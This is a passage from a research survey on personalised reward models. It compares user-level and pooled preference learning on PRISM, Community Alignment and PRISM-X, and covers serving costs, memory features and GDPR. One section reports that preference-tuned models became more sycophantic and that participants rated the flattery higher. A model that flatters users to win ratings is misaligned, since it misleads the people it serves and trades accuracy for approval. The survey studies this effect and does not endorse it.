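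In the Reddit summary data, by contrast, a few workers made thousands of comparisons each, which is plenty for learning what those workers like. But ten people can't represent the range of tastes in a large population, and their judgements of summaries may not carry over to other tasks.

#### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a site for paid research. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and how they wanted an AI model to behave. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations on subjects they chose: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

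At the start of each conversation, up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The favourite model then continued alone and gave two replies at each turn. The median of 19 comparisons counts each turn once. Researchers can extract more because a turn with four ratings contains six pairs, though these are not six independent choices. They can also end up with far fewer after selecting data, as Bose and colleagues did when they tested LoRe with under four comparisons per participant.

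Several of these design choices affect what a reward model can learn from PRISM:

- The two replies in later turns came from the same model, so they were more alike and received closer ratings. These pairs reveal less about taste than the opening ones.
- Participants wrote their own prompts. When two people make different choices, it is hard to tell whether they disagree or just asked about different things.
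- The researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings. PRISM is therefore a poor place to look for differences like the one between Ana and Ben.
- Two thirds of the conversations were meant to be about values or controversies, where people probably disagree more than they do in everyday use.

#### Community Alignment

Meta's dataset has more comparisons per person, which allows more precise estimates of each person's tastes. The standard error for a single taste is about 0.24 with 67 comparisons and 0.46 with 19. Annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose their favourite of four responses to prompts that they wrote or Meta supplied. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's choices among the same responses.

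Meta also changed how it generated the responses. Developers usually sample them independently from one or more language models, and the results tend to express similar values. For the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss", some users may want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. If all four replies are secular, users' choices can't reveal this difference, however many comparisons they make.

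Zhang and colleagues tested the problem on PRISM's prompts. They replaced the participants' choices with those of an AI judge that always favoured one kind of value, such as traditional over secular, and trained policies on the judge's choices. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, the trained policies expressed the favoured value more strongly than the untrained model only about half the time. They then asked a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". Policies trained on these responses expressed the favoured value more strongly than the untrained model in roughly 70–90% of cases.

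Community Alignment uses this approach for the first turn of each conversation, with three deliberately varied responses and one ordinary one. Each comparison is then more informative about values, but only those on which the model happens to vary its answers. The varied responses may also differ from those a policy would normally produce. Oko and colleagues showed that such a mismatch can make a pooled reward model's mistakes more harmful, so a dataset that is better for finding differences between people is not necessarily better for training one policy for all of them.

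## Whether user-level models serve real people better

Better datasets are useful to a developer only if user-level models can use them to produce responses that people prefer. These models usually beat a pooled model easily when the users are simulated, but their lead is small or absent with real users.

### Why simulated users are easier

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a new user-level method on three sets of simulated users. The method predicted 75.4%, 64.0% and 61.3% of the choices in the three sets, compared with 49.9%, 58.4% and 48.8% for a pooled reward model.

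A pooled model rarely does as badly as chance at predicting real people's preferences, because people agree about many things, such as preferring a correct answer to a wrong one. Simulated users can lack this agreement because researchers design them to disagree. In two of the three sets, the simulated users judge responses by different qualities, such as helpfulness or honesty. In the third, each user is a different mixture of existing reward models.

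An invented example shows how much this matters. Two types of user are equally common, and everyone picks the response they like better 75% of the time. The table gives the share of choices each model predicts correctly.

| Pairs on which the types disagree | Pooled model | User-level model, type always right | User-level model, type right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 75% | 65% |
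| One in five | 70% | 75% | 73% |

The types differ equally sharply in both rows, but the largest possible gain falls from 25 points to 5. A benchmark that keeps only the pairs on which users disagree therefore measures whether a method can detect a difference in taste, but it greatly exaggerates how often that difference matters.

Some methods fail even on simulated users. Variational preference learning scored 50.2% on the set where the new method scored 75.4%, although Poddar and colleagues had reported 76.4% for it in their test with two simulated types of user. Wang and colleagues used small language models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, which may explain some of the difference.

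### Recorded choices

Rezk, Pan and colleagues retrained several user-level methods on real choices from PRISM in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (December 2025). They used the same small language model for every method and tested each method on 139 participants outside the training data, adapting to each participant from a few comparisons. The pooled model predicted 77.9% of choices. The best user-level method, PReF, predicted 74.3%, and LoRe's two versions predicted 66.0% and 67.2%.

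Those figures, from the paper's main text, are based on only one test comparison per participant, so each has a standard error of about 3.5 points. On the full test set, reported in an appendix, the pooled model scored 64.5% and PReF 62.7%. The top two models keep their order, but the lead is half as large. The pooled model's score also fell by 13 points, too large a drop to be explained by chance, so the single comparisons were probably easier than the rest.

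On Reddit summaries, by contrast, PAL predicted 87.0% of choices and LoRe 82.6%, while the pooled model predicted 73.7%. But Rezk and colleagues describe these preferences only as "binary stylistic", which sounds like the preferences of the artificial users in PAL's own experiment, each of whom always liked either long summaries or short ones.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the real codes of 40 Reddit annotators, and the advantage of user-level models almost disappeared. With 150 training comparisons per annotator, PAL predicted 66.5% of choices, LoRe 68.6% and the pooled model 68.1%. PAL seems unlikely to reach 87% on real annotators in one study and 66.5% in another, so the higher figure probably belongs with the simulated results.

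Cai and colleagues also propose a method, meta reward modeling (MRM), which scores responses by a weighted sum of shared features, as LoRe does. During training, it repeatedly adapts the weights to a tenth of one user's comparisons, tests them on the rest, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next adaptation will work better. Users whose choices it predicts badly count more in training.

MRM scored 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 64.4% for the pooled model, and none of the older methods beat pooling. However, that version of MRM used features from a newer pretrained reward model than most of the other methods appear to have used. With the older features, MRM scored 64.9% on PRISM, and on the Reddit data it beat pooling by 1.0 point with 100 comparisons per annotator and by 1.2 points with 150.

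The paper also concludes that existing methods fail users with unusual tastes, because accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users is below 50%. Even with MRM, it is only about 38%. These low scores don't show that the users' tastes are unusual, because chance could produce similar ones. If a model were 65% accurate for every user and each user had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%.

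Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) made a third comparison in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They built a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from the choices of 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. To favour personalisation, they kept prompts that a language model classified as open to it and response pairs on which five AI judges disagreed.

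The pooled model still performed better, although it had an advantage because it could also train on the data that the filters removed. The table compares the three studies' results on PRISM. Each study selected its test data differently, so comparing results with pooling within a column is more meaningful than comparing them across a row.

| Method | Rezk and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Ryan and colleagues, 8B model |
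|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.5% | 64.4% | 64.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 60.3% | 64.3% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 62.5% | 61.5% | 54.2% |
| LoRe, better version | 60.3% | 63.0% | not tested |
| PReF | 62.7% | not tested | not tested |
| MRM | not tested | 65.3% | not tested |

These results also cast doubt on LoRe's published lead of 8.5 points on PRISM. Rezk and colleagues report that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce the result, because of a problem in the data preparation.

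Ryan and colleagues' own method, SynthesizeMe, has a language model guess why a user made each choice and write a short description of that user. An AI judge then gets this description and some of the user's past choices in its prompt. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, this raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. Using the past choices alone did at least as well, at 62.0% and 57.8%. Adding the descriptions to a reward model trained on everyone's choices changed accuracy by about a point at most, well within the margin of error.

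The descriptions may not be very personal. PRISM participants had written down what they wanted from an AI model, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each description matched these wishes. It rated 56% of the descriptions a strong match for the right participant's wishes, and about 47% a strong match for a random participant's.

#### A benchmark with written preferences

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, isolated personal preference differently, using 2,830 questions from different people, each with a list of points that the person wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered the points and another that avoided them. With the list in its prompt, Gemini picked the response that covered the points about 98% of the time. Without any information about the person, it did so 72–76% of the time, the best result among the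 models tested.

Ma and colleagues attribute the missing accuracy to personal preferences and say the two responses are equally good in general. But their human raters scored the preferred responses modestly higher for helpfulness, at 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the others. An answer that deliberately avoids what someone wanted to know is likely to be less helpful to other people too, which would explain why models can often pick the preferred response without knowing who asked.

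The benchmark gives mixed evidence on user-level methods. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, variational preference learning beat the Bradley-Terry baseline by 6 to 10 points on two of three subjects. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the baseline beat every user-level method on all three. Each person appears only once, so the benchmark can't test whether a model can use someone's earlier choices to predict later ones.

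### From ranking responses to writing them

A reward model that correctly predicts a user's choices may still not lead to better responses for that user. Reward models are usually tested on choosing between two finished responses, but a developer might use one to produce new responses by selecting among a policy's outputs, training the policy, or guiding the text word by word.

Each of these uses can fail differently. If all sixteen answers the policy writes are detailed, knowing that Ana prefers short ones won't help much in choosing among them. Training the policy to produce high-scoring responses may steer it toward ones that the reward model overrates. Word-by-word guidance adds the reward model's score to the policy's own preference for each possible next word, so the reward model has to score unfinished responses even though it was trained only on complete ones.

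Rezk and colleagues tested word-by-word guidance on a task with a known answer, writing titles for researchers' papers. They scored each generated title from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the real one. The pooled reward model ranked 85.0% of title pairs correctly and LoRe ranked 65.6%, but when each guided a 7-billion-parameter model, the generated titles scored 46.0 with either one. The same model's titles scored 45.5 with no guidance.

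This mismatch comes partly from the design of the test. The rejected title in each pair belonged to another paper on a similar subject, so a reward model could often identify the right title by matching it to the abstract, without learning anything about the author's style. The experiment also shows that a reward model's scores can be misleading when it evaluates titles it guided. The pooled model scored those titles above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although they were barely closer to the real titles.

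Ma and colleagues compared each of six reward models' accuracy on their benchmark with the quality of the text it was used to produce. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model chose the best of sixteen responses and 0.37 when it was used to train the policy. With only six models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, although they call the benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. The least accurate reward model led to the second-best text in both tests.

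#### Past examples in the prompt

For the paper titles, the best method needed no reward model. Rezk and colleagues chose eight of the author's earlier preferences for their relevance to the new abstract and put them in the 7-billion-parameter model's prompt, which raised the score to 48.9. With eight random examples, the score was 47.4. The examples did not improve the results of the smallest model they tested, which had half a billion parameters.

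Past comparisons seem less useful when a reward model has to infer a user's tastes from them. Wang and colleagues trained reward models to take a user's earlier comparisons as input, then reversed all the labels so each prompt described a person with the opposite tastes. On average, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. On one set of simulated users, such a reward model reached 97% accuracy on its training data but 53% on new data, which suggests it had memorised particular examples.

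A model writing a title can imitate the style of the author's earlier titles, but a model judging two responses has to work out which of their many differences made the user prefer one. Wang and colleagues' method uses each past comparison to adjust a small part of the reward model's weights, rather than relying on the prompt. When they reversed the labels, 78% of the model's correct predictions changed.

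Describing the user in the prompt can also make responses worse. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) gave five recent language models facts about real users that human annotators had considered relevant to a request. The annotators judged 55% of the personalised responses to be no better than generic ones. Personalisation made responses from two of the models worse on average.

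Several AI judges gave higher ratings to responses that openly mentioned something about the user, but this mattered little to the annotators. However, the annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, so they may have missed changes the users would have liked.

### The PRISM-X experiment

*PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, let people judge models trained on their own earlier choices. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original study, 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants returned. Each of them compared four models without knowing which was which:

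- the base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further training
- the same model after ordinary DPO on all of PRISM's comparisons
- the same model after P-RLHF's version of DPO, with a learned prefix for each participant
- a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a description of the participant in its prompt.

Participants wrote an opening prompt, saw one response from each of four models and chose their favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked and rated the conversations, and said how much they would pay for each model. They did this for four subjects: anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing, which had not been a subject in the original study.

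| Model | Favourite first response | Rating compared with base, out of 100 | Weekly payment compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base model | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Training on PRISM clearly helped, and about equally on the new subject. But pooled tuning accounted for three quarters of the improvement in ratings, and individual tuning scored only 1.46 points higher than pooled tuning. The advantage of individual tuning was statistically significant for ratings, just short of significance for first choices and payments after correction for multiple tests, and far from significant for final rankings. Based on the first choices, someone picking between only the two tuned models would choose the individual one about 53% of the time.

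Even this small gap may have little to do with individual tastes, because the two models had different training objectives as well as different information about users. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the personalised objective helped new annotators, who had no prefix of their own, just as much as those who had one. *PRISM-X* could have tested whether the personal prefixes were responsible for the gain by also showing participants the individually tuned model with the generic prefix or somebody else's, and checking whether they liked those versions just as much.

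The participants' impressions are not a reliable guide either. When asked which response felt most personalised, they ranked the four models in the same order as for preference. They placed the pooled model, which had no information about them, above the prompted model, which had a description of them.

Prompting had a poor average rating, but ratings differed between two kinds of description. Models given only demographic details, such as age and employment status, got a mean rating of 52. Those also given GPT-4o's summary of the participant's stated wishes and past choices got 59, about the same as the base model.

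#### Length and flattery

Length explains much of the tuned models' success. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for prompting. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being someone's first choice by 1.57, so the tuned models' extra 49 characters alone would multiply their odds by about 1.25 relative to the base model. The actual multipliers were 1.31 for pooled tuning and 1.46 for individual tuning. For prompting, length alone would give 0.82, close to the actual 0.80.

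Individual tuning still had a significant advantage over the base model after adjusting for length, while the advantage of pooled tuning shrank more. The paper concludes that the personal prefixes captured more than a preference for longer text. The adjustment might also have removed some real personalisation, because it gives a model no credit for learning to write more for some users and less for others.

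The tuned models also flattered people more. GPT-5.4 rated every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the tuned models scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy, which includes unwarranted praise and avoiding disagreement, 0.63 higher for acting like a friend, and 0.46 higher for giving specific answers. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even among conversations of equal length. If these relationships are causal, greater specificity raised the tuned models' ratings by about 2.2 points, and greater sycophancy raised them by about 1.1.

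A higher rating therefore doesn't prove that a model serves someone better. *PRISM-X* cites other research in which sycophantic AI made people behave less considerately towards others. The figures above combine both tuned models, so they don't show whether individual tuning flatters people more than pooled tuning does. Individual tuning could flatter people more, because a model of one person's choices can learn which kinds of agreement that person rewards.

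#### How far the result generalises

The experiment tested only one user-level method, on an 8-billion-parameter model that was already old. According to the paper, prompting would probably work better with a stronger model and more carefully designed prompts. The training data were also old, but 92% of participants agreed that what they had written about their wishes in 2023 still applied.

Pooled tuning may also have been unusually strong here. It used choices from a diverse group that included everyone who later judged it. And when people return to the same subjects, their prompts contain clues about what they want, which a pooled model can use.

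### Simulated and real users compared

*PRISM-X* repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o received the participant's demographic details, their account of how they wanted AI to behave and their description of their values. The simulated users held their own conversations with the four models and ranked them in the same overall order as the real participants.

The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. A simulated user picked the same favourite as the real one in 32.3% of trials, against 25% for random guessing. Always picking the individually tuned model would have been about as accurate, since it was the most popular after the conversations, with roughly a third of first places. When GPT-4o instead read the participant's real conversations, it picked the right favourite 40.1% of the time. The participants' own ratings and rankings of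 the same conversations agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

The order of the conversations also influenced GPT-4o far more than it did people. Its simulated users ranked the first model they read about highest in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%. People ranked the model in each of the four screen positions highest between 23% and 29% of the time.

The simulated conversations also differed from the real ones. GPT-4o tended to raise familiar policy questions, such as universal basic income, while people also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated users varied less than real people, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing, and praised the models far more. In real conversations, flattery from either side tended to increase flattery from the other, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less so.

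Real conversations are also harder to learn from. Zhang and colleagues had a language model list facts about users from their past conversations. The share of facts that annotators rejected or doubted was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for simulated ones. The most common mistake was overgeneralising, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French.

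GPT-4o is an old model, and researchers have since trained language models to imitate users. But many of the results that favour user-level methods come from simulations at least as simple as this one. Such simulations can be adequate for ranking a few models by overall popularity, but they are a poor way to test whether a model has learned what one person wants.

### Why the gains are small

The most obvious explanation is that each person makes too few comparisons. A typical PRISM participant made 19. By the earlier shrinkage formula, this would give a user's own data a weight of 0.54 when estimating one taste with a variance of 0.25. That is enough to be useful, but estimating several tastes from the same 19 comparisons would be much less reliable. Ryan and colleagues found that an AI judge's accuracy on Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each extra comparison from a user, up to the fifteen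 they tested.

More data doesn't seem to be enough, though. Li and colleagues had far more of it from each of their ten Reddit annotators, and user-level modelling still helped little. Those annotators were judging summaries for a research project, so their tastes may have had less influence on their judgments than they would in ordinary use.

Another possibility is that people's tastes differ, but rarely by enough to change which response they prefer. Suppose the value people place on one response relative to another varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the population is evenly divided between the two, knowing each person's taste exactly would raise the accuracy of predicting their choices from 50% to about 60%. If people on average value one response at 1 more than the other, accuracy would rise only from 72.0% to 72.2%, because very few people have tastes unusual enough to reverse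 the preference. Average accuracy over many recorded pairs can therefore hide real differences between people.

A policy can make more use of those differences, since it can write a response to suit the user instead of choosing between two existing ones. *PRISM-X* tested a policy that wrote its own responses and still found only a small gap. However, PRISM's 50-word limit left little room to learn about preferences for length or detail.

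The methods are also unreliable. Several of them scored close to 50% on Wang and colleagues' simulated users, even though those users certainly had very different tastes. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, a version of MRM without its special training procedure scored 63.1% on PRISM, below the pooled model, while the full version with the same features scored 64.9%. That 1.8-point gain is larger than any user-level method's lead over pooling in the three PRISM comparisons. If a user-level method fails to beat pooling, then, that is weak evidence that people want the same things.

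To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could ask several hundred people to make about 100 comparisons each, on shared prompts, with some questions repeated and no strict word limit. The researchers could then vary how many comparisons each model receives, and have each person judge responses tailored to their own tastes, to a stranger's and to the population's average.

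## What each approach costs to build, run and govern

Even a small improvement could justify user-level reward models if they cost little enough. Storing one person's tastes can take only a few dozen bytes, but acting on them can slow down every response, and keeping records of who chose what creates legal duties.

### What changes at each step

The table follows the pipeline from data collection to testing. The column for paired comparisons describes Shirali and colleagues' correction to DPO. This correction needs two linked comparisons from each person.

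| Step | Pooling | Sign estimator | Paired comparisons | Hidden groups | Per-user parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers to store | None | None | A temporary code for each pair | A lasting code for each annotator | A lasting code for each annotator and user |
| Fitting | One model, standard loss | One model, new loss | A model of pairs of choices, then corrected DPO | Several models, over several rounds | Shared features and a few weights per person |
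| Extra settings | None | How quickly to sharpen the loss | Strength of the correction | Number of groups | Number of features, amount of shrinkage |
| Enrolling a new user | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Enough comparisons to choose a group | Enough comparisons to estimate the weights |
| Producing responses | One policy | One policy | One policy | One policy, or one per group | One policy, or some way of adapting to each user |
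| Changing tastes | Collect new data and retrain | Collect new data and retrain | Collect new pairs and retrain | Move users between groups, and refit if the groups change | Update the user's weights, and retrain if new features matter |
| Testing | Held-out comparisons | Held-out comparisons, and a check for symmetric tastes | Held-out pairs | Several starting points, and results for each group | Held-out comparisons from each user, and responses that the user judges |

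Storing an eight-byte identifier with each of a million comparisons adds only 8 MB. The sign estimator doesn't need identifiers, but it assumes symmetric tastes, which a developer generally can't check from anonymous comparisons. Testing that assumption properly requires linked data from at least a sample of people.

Fitting hidden groups can take much more training than fitting one pooled model. Suppose a developer runs four rounds of EM with four groups, and each fit goes through its data once. Chakraborty and colleagues' version puts each comparison in one group, so it needs about as much training as four pooled models. EM-DPO trains every policy on everybody's comparisons, so it needs about as much as 16 pooled models. Trying every number of groups from two to five would raise EM-DPO's total to 56.

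Shared features need only one main training run for each number of features the developer tries, but the result can be hard to inspect. The specialised scoring functions that Wang and colleagues trained are easier to understand, but they add three settings to the training objective. In a test on forum questions about four subjects, Wang and colleagues took the 50 questions for which the router relied most on each function. On average, 85% of these came from the function's main subject, compared with 61% in the usual version. After adapting such a model to a user, a developer can see which functions gained weight and have some idea of what that means.

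Testing whether users benefit is also expensive. If people prefer individually tuned responses to those tuned on pooled data 53% of the time, as the first choices in *PRISM-X* suggest, a developer needs about 2,200 side-by-side choices for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing on recorded comparisons costs less but may not predict how a reward model will perform in use. Rezk and colleagues used reward models to steer policies of three sizes on Reddit summaries, then measured how accurately the steered policies' scores ranked pairs of summaries. The rank correlation between that accuracy and the reward models' accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31. PAL, the most accurate reward model, couldn't steer a policy word by word.

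### Storing a million users' tastes

The most direct way to use a user-level reward is to train a separate policy for each user. If training each policy took ten minutes on one chip, a million users would require 19 years of chip time, and the policies would need retraining whenever the underlying model changed. Storing the policies would also take far more space than storing the preferences they reflect.

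| Stored for each user | Size per user | Size for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Ten 32-bit numbers | 40 bytes | 40 MB |
| A written description of 2,000 characters | 2 kB | 2 GB |
| A learned prefix, ten tokens long | 82 kB | 82 GB |
| A small adapter with 4.19 million numbers | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| A larger adapter, of rank 64 | 0.34 GB | 340 TB |
| A policy with 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 16 PB |

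An adapter is a small addition to a shared policy. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and computes $Wx+BAx$, where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536 at rank 8. The table's figure of 4.19 million is for 64 such pairs.

Storing adapters of this size is affordable. *SPRInG* (2026) keeps a 6.2 MB adapter and 0.3 MB of history for each user. For a million users, that would be 6.5 TB, which fits on one large drive.

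Private adapters also store much of the same information repeatedly. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) trained separate adapters for users and found that 32 shared directions accounted for 54–68% of the squared size of the changes in other users' adapters. They then built a system that keeps most of the adaptation in shared components and fits only eight numbers (16 bytes) for each user. The shared components take up about 151 MB, so the system needs less storage than private adapters once there are 17 users.

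This system did better than private adapters on all six tasks tested. The tasks were to predict labels, ratings and text from people's past records, so the results don't show whether eight numbers can represent what someone wants from a chatbot.

A learned prefix can be equally compact. Storing all ten tokens of the prefix in full would take 82 kB per user, but *PRISM-X* builds every prefix from a shared bank of components, so each user needs only one weight per component.

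### Where response time is the obstacle

A server can keep only some adapters in GPU memory and has to fetch the others when their users send a request, which delays the first word of the response. At 3 GB per second, fetching a 6.2 MB adapter takes 2 milliseconds and a 0.34 GB adapter about a tenth of a second. Fetching a whole 16 GB policy would take more than five seconds.

*Scute* (2026) shows how much this can matter when a server is busy. With adapters of a few megabytes for 1,024 customers, one graphics card produced 932 tokens per second. A standard server that used larger LoRA versions, and had to load many of them from storage, produced 464 and took 65 times as long on average to start responding.

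The developer could avoid extra computation on each token by merging a user's adapter into the policy, but that copy of the policy could then serve only that user. Keeping adapters separate lets users share the policy. However, servers save time by reusing computation on text that many requests share, such as a developer's standing instructions, and they generally can't reuse it across adapters.

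Nobody has published much evidence about doing this for a million people. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, reviewed 62 systems. Among the 47 that gave the number of adapters tested, the median main experiment used 20, and only ten reported any test with 1,000 or more. Kliukovkin also found no public record of language-model traffic showing which adapter each request used.

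#### Choosing among several responses

If the developer leaves the policy unchanged and picks the best of several responses for each user, the selection step is quick. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's selector has about 100,000 parameters and runs in milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

Generating the responses takes the most computation, and Rezk and colleagues consider it too slow for personalisation. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) presents it as more practical, because a server can generate two responses at the same time, which doubles the computation but adds only a modest delay. But the user can't start reading until the system has finished the responses and chosen one. At 24 milliseconds per token, the user waits about seven seconds for a 300-token response that would otherwise appear as the policy wrote it.

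#### Steering each token

Word-by-word guidance lets the user read the response as it is generated, but each word may take much longer. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) explains that the basic method must run the reward model on every candidate for every token. Faster versions score all the candidates at once. *SyRuP* (2026) compares several methods using a policy with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Time per token, relative to no steering | Time for 300 tokens |
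|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.00 | 7.3 seconds |
| Small reward component attached to the policy | 1.04 | 7.7 seconds |
| GenARM, a separate reward model designed for single tokens | 2.80 | 20 seconds |
| ARGS, the method Rezk and colleagues used | 5.13 | 38 seconds |
| DeAL, which also looks ahead | 16.83 | 123 seconds |

The small component barely slows the policy, but it improves instruction following less than GenARM does. It raised an AI judge's average score for following instructions from 3.25 to 3.43 out of 5, while GenARM reached 3.74. Putting asterisks around the instructions raised the score to 3.56 and took no extra time. These tests used written instructions rather than tastes learned from comparisons, so the timings are more relevant here than the scores.

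### New users and changing tastes

Enrolling a new user needn't involve any training for that person. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026), as in variational preference learning, an encoder turns the user's history into a short list of numbers, $z_u$. The system then inserts it into a shared adapter:

$$\Delta W = B\,\mathrm{diag}(z_u)\,A.$$

Each number strengthens, weakens or reverses one of the adapter's directions. $A$ and $B$ stay the same for everyone.

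Even a little history from each user may help. On one task, Sui and colleagues' system classified 80.6% of items correctly with one past record per user and 82.2% with full histories, compared with 78.3% for a model without personalisation.

Old comparisons become a problem when a user's tastes change. Suppose a user makes 20 choices typical of one hidden group and then adopts another group's tastes. EM will keep the user in the old group until the new choices outweigh the old ones, which could take about 20 more choices. The developer can give old choices less weight, but then has less evidence about users whose tastes haven't changed.

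Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy try to detect changes in a user's taste instead. Their system predicts how the user will rate the response it selects, compares this with the actual rating and keeps a running average of the errors. The latest error makes up 70% of that average, so a sudden change in taste raises the average at once, and the system starts trying responses whose ratings are less certain. But one careless rating can have the same effect. Ghafouri and colleagues found many such inconsistencies in PRISM, so a system that reacts this quickly will sometimes respond to noise.

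### Putting the user in the prompt

Developers can also personalise responses without a user-level reward model. They store text about the user, select the parts that seem relevant to a request and add them to the prompt. The policy can use them like any other instruction or fact.

Several large companies describe their products this way. ChatGPT originally saved facts that users asked it to remember. Since April 2025, it has also drawn on past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system that updates memories in the background, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* (2026) dates this system to June 2026. OpenAI had to cut the computing power needed to maintain this text about fivefold before offering the system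 to free users.

Google's Gemini can draw on a user's email, photos and searches. Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, writes in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini refers to emails and photos when it replies but isn't trained directly on them. Google does train on some prompts and responses after filtering or obscuring personal details. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* calls the difficulty of fitting the right material into the prompt the "context packing problem".

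Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes short files on different topics, which users can edit. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) gives the example of suggesting a country music show based on the user's home town, family and recently watched videos. Microsoft said in February 2026 that 365 Copilot remembers things like a user's communication style.

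OpenAI and Google don't mention fitting a reward model to each user when they describe these features. They may fit such models elsewhere, but adding text to the prompt is an established way to personalise a product.

One reason may be that users can read and correct text. Woodward warns that Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course that they love golf, when they only go because their son plays. The user can fix this by telling Gemini. A user who disagreed with ten learned weights would have no obvious way to change them except by making more comparisons.

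Text also works well for facts about a user, such as which camera they own or that they are vegetarian. But the policy must process the text each time it appears, which takes extra compute. In *PRISM-X*, prompting used 38 times as many tokens as individual tuning, and participants liked it less.

### Personal data and consent

Any of these records may fall under the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and lists identification numbers and online identifiers among the things that can identify someone. Replacing Ana's name with a random code is what the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. Under Recital 26, her comparisons are still personal data if someone could use additional information, such as the developer's account records, to link them to her.

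In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everybody. An outside researcher who receives coded comparisons without the key might be unable to identify anyone in them. But people reveal a lot in their prompts, and a long history that mentions a town, a job and an illness could identify its author without the key. A pooled dataset can contain such prompts too.

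Under the GDPR, developers need a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one of the six bases in Article 6, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Article 9 sets stricter rules for data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or health, and the Court of Justice held in 2022 that these rules also apply when data reveal such things indirectly. Weights learned from someone's choices about abortion or immigration could indirectly reveal their political or religious views.

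*PRISM-X* asked participants for consent both to the new study and to linking it with their earlier data. Participants viewed personalisation more favourably when it used preferences they had deliberately given than when it used what a system inferred from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. This is a reason to prefer comparisons to automatic memory.

Companies differ in which personalization features they turn on by default. Google leaves connections to other apps off. Google's *Personal Intelligence* excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria from the test version. Anthropic turns memory on for individual accounts but does not store sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics unless the user allows it.

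### Deleting a person's influence

If Ana asks a developer to delete her data, the developer can easily remove the weights or adapter trained only for her. Text can be harder to delete because it may exist in several places. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, along with any copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Depending on a user's settings, it may use chats and memories to train its models.

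Once Ana's comparisons have been used to fit parameters shared with other people, the developer must refit those parameters without her data to remove its influence exactly. That influence is usually small in a large dataset: if 4,000 annotators contribute equally, Ana supplies 0.025% of the comparisons. If she is in a hidden group of two, she supplies half of the group's comparisons, so someone could infer much more about her from that group's model, and the model would change much more if she left.

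Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have personal data erased in certain circumstances, including when they withdraw consent and the developer has no other legal basis. Whether this right applies to shared parameters depends on whether they contain personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, deliberately or through ordinary queries, is insignificant.

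A developer that keeps no identifiers may be unable to find Ana's comparisons. Under Article 11, it doesn't have to collect or keep identifying information just to comply with the GDPR. Pooling can therefore protect privacy, but it makes it harder to tell how the model treats any particular person.

### Reinforced beliefs and overridden preferences

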